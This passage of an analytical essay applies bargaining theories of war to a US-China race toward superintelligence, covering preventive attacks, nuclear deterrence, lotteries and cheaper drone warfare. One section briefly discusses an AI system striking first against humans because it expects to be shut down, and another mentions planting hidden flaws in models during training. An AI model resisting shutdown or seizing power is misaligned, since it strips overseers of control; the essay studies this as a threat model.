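The main reason to expect fast progress is that AI systems increasingly do the work that produces better AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outdoing people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half also saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outdoing people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times faster. Forecast dates have since moved much earlier, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 are better evidence than a survey because AI models actually made them.

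Faster research doesn't immediately make an army stronger, because new weapons still depend on factories and training. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, assumes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI. He also didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, a forecast that looks less reliable after the results of 2026. Even if AGI arrives sooner, absorbing it could still take as long as he assumes.

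The delay matters because governments bargain based on military odds rather than AI test scores. Suppose models went from human level to far beyond it in one year, but the leader's armed forces needed five years to gain the full advantage. In the earlier takeoff example, where a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rising state could then satisfy its rival with concessions. If AI cut the delay to two years by designing the factories and running the training, the rival would attack.

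Cyberattacks are the clearest exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Within weeks of getting a new AI model, a state could have a new way of disabling its rival's networks. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for cyber operations than for drones, ships or missile defences.

### Would the leader stay ahead?

A small lead could grow quickly. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how the first group to automate AI research could widen its lead over the others and then use its AI to interfere with their projects. If AI made research ten times faster, a state six months behind would lack progress that used to take five years.

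However, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, expect the United States and China to reach major AI milestones at nearly the same time. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, they point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with Western ones on important benchmarks despite American export controls. They add that a state with a short lead would hesitate to gamble on it, because the state would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last.

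Spies could also shorten a lead. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American project to build superintelligence would struggle to keep its weights secret, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The rival would keep pace if its espionage worked, leaving the leader with little gain, but would fall behind and have more reason to attack if it failed. Extreme security would probably also mean concentrating the work in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

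A lead in chips is more likely to last than a lead in models, because a data centre can't be copied like a stolen model. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete if it had far fewer chips, even if it stole American models. But a state with nuclear weapons doesn't have to match its rival's AI to keep its independence.

### Could AI overcome a nuclear deterrent?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its rivals without touching their nuclear forces, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. At the higher level, it would end nuclear deterrence. AI might do this by revealing submarines, finding every mobile missile launcher, or running a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence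 to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Fearon thinks AGI is very unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. No matter how well its armies fought, a state could remove the threat to its cities only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or by stopping every one that was launched or smuggled in.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. The defender could make this harder with cheap decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors involved may be impossible for any computer that physics allows. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

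Nobody could test such a strike, so small errors in estimating the chance of each step could make the overall estimate badly wrong. Suppose the strike needed 300 independent steps to succeed. It would work 74 percent of the time if each step had a 99.9 percent chance of success, but only 5 percent of the time if each had a 99 percent chance. A simulation could easily be too inaccurate to distinguish 99.9 percent from 99 percent. Fearon therefore doubts that AGI could ever give leaders much confidence in a first strike.

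A cyberattack on the rival's command system might remove the need to find its weapons. But the rival could repair the damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repair was finished. Nuclear states already keep much of their command systems disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon expects them to go further if AI makes hacking easier. They could also protect their radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper.

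A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and even a superintelligence can't predict a random choice it has no information about. Even if a state could stop every missile, its rivals could smuggle small bombs into its cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead a very long way, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

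### Bidding with nuclear risk

If neither side can disarm the other, a crisis between them becomes Fearon's auction in nuclear risk. A simple calculation shows why the stronger army doesn't settle the outcome. Suppose a side that stands firm gets something worth v, unless the crisis ends in a nuclear war that costs it C. Giving way is worth zero. If r is the risk of nuclear war, standing firm is worth (1 − r)v − rC, which is positive as long as

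r < v / (v + C).

Suppose the leader in AI demands a concession it values at 1, while its rival believes its own survival is at stake and values that survival at 10.

| Side | Value of the stake | Cost of nuclear war | Highest risk it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leader | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Rival | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| AI leader that can block most of the damage | 1 | 10 | 9% |

In the first two rows, the rival can outbid the leader however many drones the leader has. This is why Fearon thinks that AGI would give its owner little power to coerce a nuclear state over that state's vital interests. The last row poses a difficulty for his view, because AI that reduced the damage the leader expected, without eliminating it, could still make the leader much bolder.

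Fearon accepts that AI could improve a first strike in this limited way. He expects the rival to restore its deterrent with decoys, more weapons and new delivery systems, though he adds that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. His answer depends on the rival having enough time to respond. It could probably keep up in a takeoff lasting several years, but might not in one lasting a few months.

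Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon discounts superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of. They point out that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They also repeat a suggestion that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon has no answer to the possibility that an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons.

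He anticipates this objection and replies that if we may imagine any ability at all, the only sensible policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make no sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. That is a good argument against planning around unlimited powers, but it doesn't make them less likely. His detailed points about submarines, decoys and smuggling are more persuasive, and they show that the third premise requires a much larger advantage than its defenders often suggest.

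Even if Fearon is right, AI could shift power over less vital stakes. He notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses, though, that AI would favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. The United States could lose a great deal of influence in Asia without any threat to its territory. Under Fearon's 1995 argument, a declining state may fight to avoid that kind of loss too.

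But nuclear weapons make fighting over such a loss far more costly. In the running example, the declining state attacks once its chance of winning falls by more than 0.15. If war cost each side as much as a whole round's prize, instead of a tenth of it, the declining state would have no reason to attack even if its chance fell from 0.6 to zero. Preventive action between nuclear powers therefore makes sense mainly if the attacker can keep it small.

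### Beliefs about AI

Governments act on what they expect AI to do, which may be very different from what it can do. Mueller argues that these expectations matter more for peace than the real pace of progress. A government could attack a rival to stop it from gaining a first-strike ability that AI would never have provided, or do nothing while the rival developed a real one.

Leaders may well fail to see the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than influential Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Spies could tell the Chinese government what an American model can do now, but the government would still have to predict how that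 would affect the balance of power.

China may also prefer to let the United States go first. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, in which Chinese leaders copy American advances and count on putting them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research they hope to copy. Rendall and colleagues say China isn't obviously acting, at least in public, as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were racing either, since it has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell some quite advanced chips to China.

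However, beliefs could change quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought the first state to build AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Recommendations in an exercise are weak evidence about real wars, but this pattern is what we would expect if Mueller is right.

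Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, that advisers could make government leaders readier to attack by explaining how powerful AI may become. Keeping leaders ignorant is hardly a good policy either. Mueller recommends that a state in the lead avoid exaggerating what AGI would do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by making such claims.

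### Why the case for racing is also a case for attacking

Katzke and Futerman use these beliefs to argue against a US race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and China knows this, then China has reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. People who want the United States to race usually start from the same two premises but conclude that it must get there first.

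They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, but its power use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

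The bargaining theory suggests another way out, which is a deal that leaves China better off than an attack. Katzke and Futerman think a deal is possible, because in their view neither side really wants to race. They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two figures, since as it stands a state should hold back whatever its rival does.)

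If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). A state should therefore hold back if q is more than one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

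Katzke and Futerman put a low value on winning the race because the winner might provoke a war or lose control of its AI. A few people might also use the AI to seize power at home, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy. A government that worried less about these dangers would put a higher value on winning, and it might race even if it had underestimated them.

### Could an attack work at a bearable cost?

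Delaney lists actions that China might take against an American project, from least to most severe. The list starts with cyberattacks and sabotage by hired criminals, followed by assassinations of leading researchers and then missile strikes. The most severe action is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that would damage power grids and electronics across the country. He counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months.

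He gives several reasons to think a determined attacker could manage this. Most AI computing takes place in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are vulnerable to sabotage. An attacker could also insert hidden flaws into a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

The attacks that a state could most easily deny would probably do the least damage. Mueller doubts that a few small strikes could cripple an AI industry as large and varied as the American one. Missile strikes could do more, but the United States would know who had launched them, and China would risk nuclear retaliation. Nobody knows whether an attack could do enough damage to matter without leading the victim to start a war.

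Mueller adds that making attacks unlikely to succeed doesn't deter a state that would lose almost nothing by trying. In the running example, delaying the shift in power by one round was worth 0.32 to the declining state. A covert attack with a one in ten chance of achieving that would be worth trying if the state expected to lose less than 0.032 by it, including through retaliation. A state that is behind might even welcome retaliation in kind, because it would lose a weaker AI programme in exchange for damaging a stronger one. Cyberattacks and sabotage are therefore much more likely than open war.

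A rival would also have no obvious moment to attack, because computing power grows a little each month and a leader could keep every step too small to provoke a response. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more cautious than if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also begin with small attacks to show that it was serious, which would leave time to negotiate. But the United States might misread the first attack, or feel that it had to answer with a larger one.

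People who want to prevent such attacks disagree about whether data centres should be easy or hard to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build them far from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on inside, so that MAIM remains credible and attacks kill fewer people. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop better ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, combined with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war.

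The bargaining model gives some support to both sides. A rival has less reason to attack now if it knows that it could still sabotage the leader next year, and little reason to attack at all if the leader's data centres are so well protected that an attack would fail. The dangerous time is in between, when the data centres are still exposed but the rival can see the leader reinforcing them and may decide to attack while it still can. A state that wants to protect its data centres would do better to build in the protection from the start than to add it during a crisis.

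### Fear that someone will lose control

A state might also attack a rival's AI programme because it expects the rival to lose control of it, regardless of who is ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as a second reason for sabotage, since an AI that escaped one state's control would endanger all states. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the newest of three dangers in a race, alongside a rival winning and the race starting a war. They argue that racing makes this danger worse, because states in a hurry spend less on safety and find it harder to cooperate on safety research.

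Fear of an uncontrolled AI could make a deal easier to reach. If both governments thought such an AI might destroy them, each would gain from slowing down even if it expected to win the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers of this kind to a game model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But a government that thinks it is careful and its rival is reckless may see the danger only as a stronger reason to stop the rival.

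The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026). Rendall and colleagues, citing Goldstein among others, describe how such a conflict could begin. People might fear that an AI system was about to become too powerful to control, while the system might expect people to shut it down, so both could have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. The AI system is the rising side here. It would have trouble promising not to use its future strength, and people would have trouble promising not to switch it off while they still could. The comparison assumes that an AI system has its own goals that a bargain could satisfy, which is a much safer assumption about states.

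### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash have made the most direct attempt to answer this. As Clark reports, they consider four variables:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well preventive action would work
- what it would cost
- how certain leaders are that the rival will attack them or make excessive demands once it is stronger

The last of these adds to the model used so far, which assumes that a rising state always exploits its strength. American leaders have watched some allies grow richer and have not considered attacking them, because they didn't expect those allies to exploit their strength.

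They find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind are more likely to think they can catch up. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that war is unlikely, and that it is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends the comparison from preventive wars to preventive attacks in general.

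The comparison seems right, if only because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may soon be stronger. The leader may also be able to use its AI in the attack. But the target could still have nuclear weapons. And the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, although Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed it.

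Delaney's figures are less reassuring. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act against the American programme, and if it acted, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which is his estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months, not of the chance of war. The more dangerous case, in which China acts and the United States refuses to back down, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, on his figures.

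These numbers are one analyst's judgement, and small changes in each make a large difference to the result. If all three were 50 percent, the chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down would be 12.5 percent. A refusal would not necessarily lead to war either, since the United States might move its AI work to better-protected sites and continue it there. Delaney's estimates are therefore compatible with the conclusion that war is unlikely, if most preventive action consists of cyberattacks and sabotage.

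Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think either state might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan is a more likely route to war, because China and the United States already have reasons to fight over it besides its chip factories. Delaney notes that attacks on AI data centres would seem much less outlandish once the two were fighting.

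## Whether a winner-take-all AI race is indivisible

A government that expects the winner of an AI race to take everything may see no point in negotiating, because it can't offer its rival half a victory. The stake would then be indivisible.

Some goods are physically impossible to split. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and King Solomon couldn't give each woman half of a living baby. Other goods would be easy to split on a map, but the parties refuse, as they often have over Jerusalem. People also call a stake indivisible when a division wouldn't last because one side could use its part to take the rest, but that is a commitment problem.

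Indivisibility doesn't always lead to war. In the first example, where A had a 0.6 chance of winning, war was worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. If the prize can't be divided, the side left with nothing would rather fight. But if war cost B more than 0.40, B would prefer to give up the whole prize. Both sides will refuse to give way only if each one's cost of fighting is less than its chance of winning. Two nuclear powers would rarely meet this condition unless they valued the prize about as much as their own survival.

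### Ways to divide the indivisible

Fearon thinks states can usually create a compromise even when a stake seems indivisible. A could take the whole prize and make a side payment to B. In the example, any payment worth between 0.25 and 0.50 would leave both better off than war. The two could also link the dispute to another, and each give way on the issue it cares about less. They could take turns, or they could draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts without a war between families.

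States often don't use these methods. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts it occurred to anyone to have the candidates reign in alternate years. That would have broken too many conventions to be workable in domestic politics. European rulers had once bought, sold and partitioned land quite freely, but nationalism made this much harder. Fearon concludes that the obstacle is usually domestic politics or some other mechanism, and seldom the nature of the disputed good.

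### Why not draw lots?

Powell uses the lottery to argue that indivisibility isn't a separate cause of war at all. War is already a kind of lottery, in which A gets the prize with probability p, B gets it with probability 1 − p, and both pay to take part. Suppose they draw lots with the same odds instead. The lottery is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

to A and 1 − p to B. War is worth only p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer the lottery.

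In the example, A would get 0.60 instead of 0.50, and B would get 0.40 instead of 0.25. The lottery's odds don't have to match those of the war. Both sides do better than they would in a war if A's chance of winning the lottery is between 0.50 and 0.75, which is the original bargaining range with chances in place of shares.

Two sides that agree on a war's likely outcomes could draw lots with the same probabilities and avoid the destruction, however complicated the war. This works even for rulers who strongly prefer risk. If each side values a share x at x squared, no split can satisfy both, but a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of the whole prize and B a 0.4 chance is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B.

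Powell thinks states don't settle this way because the loser wouldn't honour the result. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word but can still expect 0.25 from fighting. If A loses, it can expect 0.50 from fighting. Whoever loses will fight, so each side can expect no more from the lottery than from going to war at once. Powell therefore counts two rationalist causes of war, private information and commitment problems, rather than Fearon's three.

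In this example, the loser of an unenforced lottery would keep its word only if it would rather lose the prize than fight. But such a state would have given up the prize anyway if its rival had been ready to fight. An unenforced lottery can therefore do little more than settle which of two states gives way when neither thinks the prize is worth a war.

### Sacred places and public claims

The political scientist Ron Hassner argues in *holy places*, a summary of his research, that sacred sites really can't be divided because of how believers experience the sacred. He applies this to the failure to settle the dispute over the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, in Jerusalem before the clashes of 2000.

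Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how politicians justify their claims to it. They choose arguments that win support at home or put pressure on an opponent, usually without wanting a lasting conflict. But these arguments can leave them unable to accept that the other side's claim has any legitimacy. She traces this process in Ulster, where she thinks other arguments could have led to a different result.

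Powell replies that it is worth studying why states bargain harder over some issues, but that this doesn't explain war, because the states would still prefer a lottery to fighting. His calculation assumes that each side cares only about who gets the prize and what the fighting costs. But a government that drew lots for a holy city might outrage its own people even if it won. Suppose A would lose s just by agreeing to the draw. The lottery is then worth p − s to A, which is less than war is worth to A if s is greater than a, its cost of fighting. In the example, a loss of more than 0.10 would make A prefer to fight, even if B were certain to honour the result.

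Given the work on sacred places, Powell's argument still holds when states care only about outcomes and costs, but it can fail when they find the lottery itself intolerable.

Even holy places are often less indivisible than they seem. *In dubious Battle on the Plains of Heav'n*, an anthropological study of the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem, describes how an 1852 decree gives three churches rights of possession over different parts of the building, while other churches may use it at set times and places. Disputes do break out, mostly between clergy over property. All these groups are Christian, which may make sharing easier, but *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces* (Hayden 2018) gives examples of sharing between religions, such as Hindus and Muslims in India. Hayden argued in earlier work that this tolerance lasts only while neither group can overcome the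 other, which looks a lot like a commitment problem.

Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that larger areas of sacred land may be easier to divide than individual shrines. From 1972, Israeli governments repeatedly declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed administration of the territory to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the remaining settlers in 2005. Sosis also quotes the political scientist Monica Toft, who warns that a belief isn't necessarily easy to change just because people created it.

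### What would the winner of an AI race take?

Two rival states can't both be first to build superintelligence, so being first is literally indivisible. But being first matters mainly because of what it might bring, and it isn't clear what a state has to be first at. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best models while another leads in robotics, manufacturing or everyday use of AI.

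A decisive strategic advantage is a better candidate for an indivisible stake. By definition, one rival has it only if the other can't resist, so the two can't divide it. But they can agree that neither will have it. The existing balance of power would then continue, and they could bargain over everything else as before.

The wealth that superintelligence might create would be easy to divide. The winner could share income, computing power or access to its AI systems, and it would be so rich that giving up a small share would matter little to it. Suppose each state values a share x of the gains at the square root of x. If the winner gave another state a tenth of the gains, the winner would keep about 95 percent of the value it places on the whole, and the other state would get about 32 percent of the value it places on the whole. Delaney thinks other countries would find a guaranteed share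 of this wealth very attractive compared with risking a nuclear war. But a state with a decisive advantage could stop sharing at any time, so the division might not last.

### Drawing lots for superintelligence

Suppose governments A and B draw lots for the right to build superintelligence first, and the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and with it the whole prize. The draw is easy to run. Each government secretly writes down a digit from 0 to 9, they reveal the digits together, and A wins if the last digit of the sum is 5 or less, which gives it a 60 percent chance. Neither side can rig the result if the other picks its digit at random. Agreeing on the odds might be harder, since each could be optimistic about its chances in a race.

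The table shows what happens if B loses the draw, using the same costs of war as before.

| Moment | B's value from keeping the deal | B's value from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.40, if the loser will honour the result | 0.25 |
| While A is building | 0 | 0.25 |
| While A is building, if B trusts A to pay it 0.30 later | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After A has finished | Whatever A chooses to give | −0.15 |

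The bargain breaks down as soon as B loses. B can then gain by attacking, sabotaging A's project or building its own system in secret, but it has to act before A finishes.

A could offer B a consolation payment of 0.30. In a dispute over a throne this might work, because the loser keeps its army and can fight later if the payments stop. But once A had superintelligence, B could no longer threaten to fight, so A would have no need to pay. B can foresee this and won't trust the promise. Paying first wouldn't help either, because A could later take the payment back. The Mafia's lotteries may have worked partly because there would always be more contracts to share out, and a family that lost one draw could still punish cheating. A lottery for superintelligence would happen once and might leave the loser unable to punish anyone.

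Powell's argument therefore fits this imagined race better than it fits holy places. Both states would prefer a lottery to war if it could be enforced, but neither could count on the other to honour the result. If Fearon is right that a nuclear state could keep its deterrent, the race wouldn't be winner-take-all, because B could still threaten A after A finished, and A would have a reason to keep making concessions.

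### A shared project or a share of the gains

In a shared project, the two states would build and control superintelligence together, so neither would have to lose. But control is harder to divide than money. If decisions were made by majority vote and A had 60 percent of the votes, A would control everything. If each state had a veto, they would have equal control regardless of how much each had contributed. A might accept equal vetoes in return for a larger share of the income.

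Alternatively, A could build superintelligence alone and pay B part of the gains. A would keep its technical secrets, but B would have to trust A for as long as the payments were due. If A stopped paying, B might have no way to respond. A partner that broke up a shared project, by contrast, would face a rival with much of the same knowledge and perhaps a copy of the same system.

A share of the gains could therefore be enough if AI gave the leader only a moderate advantage, because B could still punish A for breaking the deal. The case for joint control grows stronger as the advantage becomes more decisive. Cautious states would prefer either arrangement to a lottery if they could trust the arrangement to hold. With the square-root values used above, an equal division of the gains is worth about 0.71 to each side, while an even chance of getting everything is worth only 0.50. Under both arrangements,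 other countries would still face the power of whoever controlled the system and might therefore have their own reasons to interfere.

### When leaders believe the winner takes all

It is far from certain that the first state to build superintelligence would take everything. Delaney thinks a state that built it alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader who had also investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because the state would still struggle to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Another expected AI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product and its military uses to spread gradually, as those of computers did.

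Some leaders talk as though the stakes were much clearer. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Bauschard quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreeing in 2026 with US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei thought Chinese projects would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He argued that democracies could slow their AI development only by as much as American companies were ahead.

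Bauschard agrees that the United States shouldn't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei doesn't show how a lead in models would become military domination. Bauschard adds that Amodei seems to assume AI would obey the Chinese government, despite warning in the same essay that it might escape human control. These are good objections to treating any lead as decisive, though they don't rule out a decisive one.

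In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones, which is some evidence against a winner-take-all race. If small leads had already begun to compound, we would expect the gap to be growing quickly. But a gap of a few months would matter far more if AI greatly sped up research.

A false belief that the winner will take all could still cause a war. In the preventive-war example, attacking was worth 2.9 to A, and waiting was worth up to 3.1 if A's chance of winning would fall only from 0.6 to 0.5. Suppose the rival's AI will in fact have only this effect, but A's leaders think there is a probability q that their chance will fall to zero, in which case waiting would be worth at most 1.1. Their estimate of the most they can get by waiting is

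(1 − q) × 3.1 + q × 1.1 = 3.1 − 2q,

which is less than 2.9 if q is above 0.1. They would attack even though they thought a winner-take-all outcome quite unlikely. Delaney's estimate is well above this threshold, and his reader's is below it. Between nuclear powers, the same belief would be more likely to lead to sabotage than to open war.

The leader's efforts to protect itself could strengthen the belief. Bauschard notes that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Goddard includes Taiwan among the territories that appear indivisible, in a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009). A dispute over AI could therefore become tied to the dispute over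 Taiwan, on which both governments already find it hard to compromise.

Public talk of a race could also make AI harder to bargain over. If Goddard's account applies, a politician who wins support by promising to beat China may later find that voters see a shared project as surrender. Hassner, in *The Path to Intractability*, suggests that territorial disputes become harder to resolve over time, as people come to see the territory as a single whole and grow less willing to accept a substitute. AI isn't territory, but if attitudes toward it harden in the same way, a division of the gains may be easier to negotiate before either government has spent years telling its people that only victory is acceptable.

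## How cheaper fighting narrows the room for a deal

AI could lower the costs of war. Drones can do work that would otherwise put pilots and soldiers at risk, and software can attack a network without anyone crossing a border. The width of the bargaining range equals the two sides' combined costs, a + b, so if each side's cost falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04.

With p = 0.6, A's share could be anything from 0.50 to 0.70 at the higher costs, and from 0.58 to 0.62 at the lower ones. The narrower range still contains a deal, so it does not by itself make war more likely. If both governments know the odds and expect them to stay the same, they can settle at 0.60 just as before. If only A's cost falls, A's minimum rises to 0.58 while B's limit stays at 0.70. A can then expect better terms, but the two still have no reason to fight.

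Lower costs matter because they leave less room for everything else that can go wrong. The table uses the numbers from the earlier examples.

| Problem | A deal can fail if | Cost of 0.10 each | Cost of 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength | A thinks the chance that B is strong is below | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Mutual optimism | The two sides' estimates of winning add up to more than | 1.20 | 1.04 |
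| Preventive war | A's odds are about to fall by more than | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Secret programme | A thinks the chance that B has one is above | 1 in 8 | 1 in 40 |
| First-strike advantage | Striking first improves the odds by more than | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In the first row, only B knows whether it has made a breakthrough. Suppose A thinks B is 80 percent likely to be strong. At the higher costs, A makes the safe demand and there is no war, but at the lower costs it risks the larger demand and the chance of war rises to 80 percent. If A thought B was only 50 percent likely to be strong, it would risk the larger demand at either cost. The chance of war would then stay at 50 percent, but each war would destroy much less. Cheaper fighting can therefore reduce the expected damage in some disputes while causing wars in others.

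In the preventive-war example, with p = 0.6 and W = 4, suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.12. A would lose 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 by letting this happen. At the higher costs of fighting, A attacks only if the loss exceeds 0.60, so B can buy it off. At the lower costs, the threshold is only 0.44, so A attacks.

This assumes that A gets all the savings from avoiding war later. In Fearon's 1995 version, B gets those savings, and the cost of war barely affects A's decision. A attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 0.105 at the higher cost or 0.101 at the lower one. Cheaper weapons are therefore most dangerous when the declining state had expected a good share of the savings.

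A narrow range is also less likely to contain a possible division if the prize can't be divided finely. Suppose the two states can divide it only into tenths, and A's chance of winning is 0.65. At the higher costs, both would accept a share of either 0.6 or 0.7 for A. At the lower costs, the range runs from 0.63 to 0.67 and includes none of the available shares, so they would need a side payment to reach a deal.

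### Which costs would AI reduce?

The model adds up everything a state loses by fighting, but AI would reduce some of these losses much more than others.

The clearest benefit of using drones is that fewer of a country's own soldiers die. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) notes that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes from 2002 to 2015 without losing a pilot. The financial saving is less certain. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million and a similarly capable Predator drone just over $4 million, but that the American drone Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million. Leaders also avoid some political blame if none of their own soldiers die.

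Sterbenz and Trager separate the cost of using force from the cost of war. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human decisions, lower both costs for a state fighting a country that can't hit back. Against a rival that can bomb the state's cities, they lower only the cost of using force, because most of the cost of war comes from the rival's retaliation.

The war in Ukraine shows how different the two costs can be. Each drone is cheap, but the war has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that tens of thousands of drones were in use on the front lines. People still controlled most of them remotely, and the drones didn't coordinate with each other. Ukraine also smuggled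 drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there, which raised the costs of the war for Russia at very little expense to Ukraine. We can't infer much from this about whether cheap drones make governments more willing to *start* a war, since Russia invaded in 2022 with a largely conventional army.

Scharre expects that, politically, "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end", even if machines do much of the fighting. If he is right, the first weeks of a war between drone fleets might do little harm to either side, but the loser would keep fighting until its people were dying. A government that considered only those first weeks would badly underestimate how much the war would harm it.

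### Are people readier to fight with uncrewed weapons?

The public seems to slightly prefer drones to soldiers. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022 for *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (2025). Each respondent read a mock news article in which their government planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen with either paratroopers or drones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones. The difference came mostly from Poland and was not significant in Germany.

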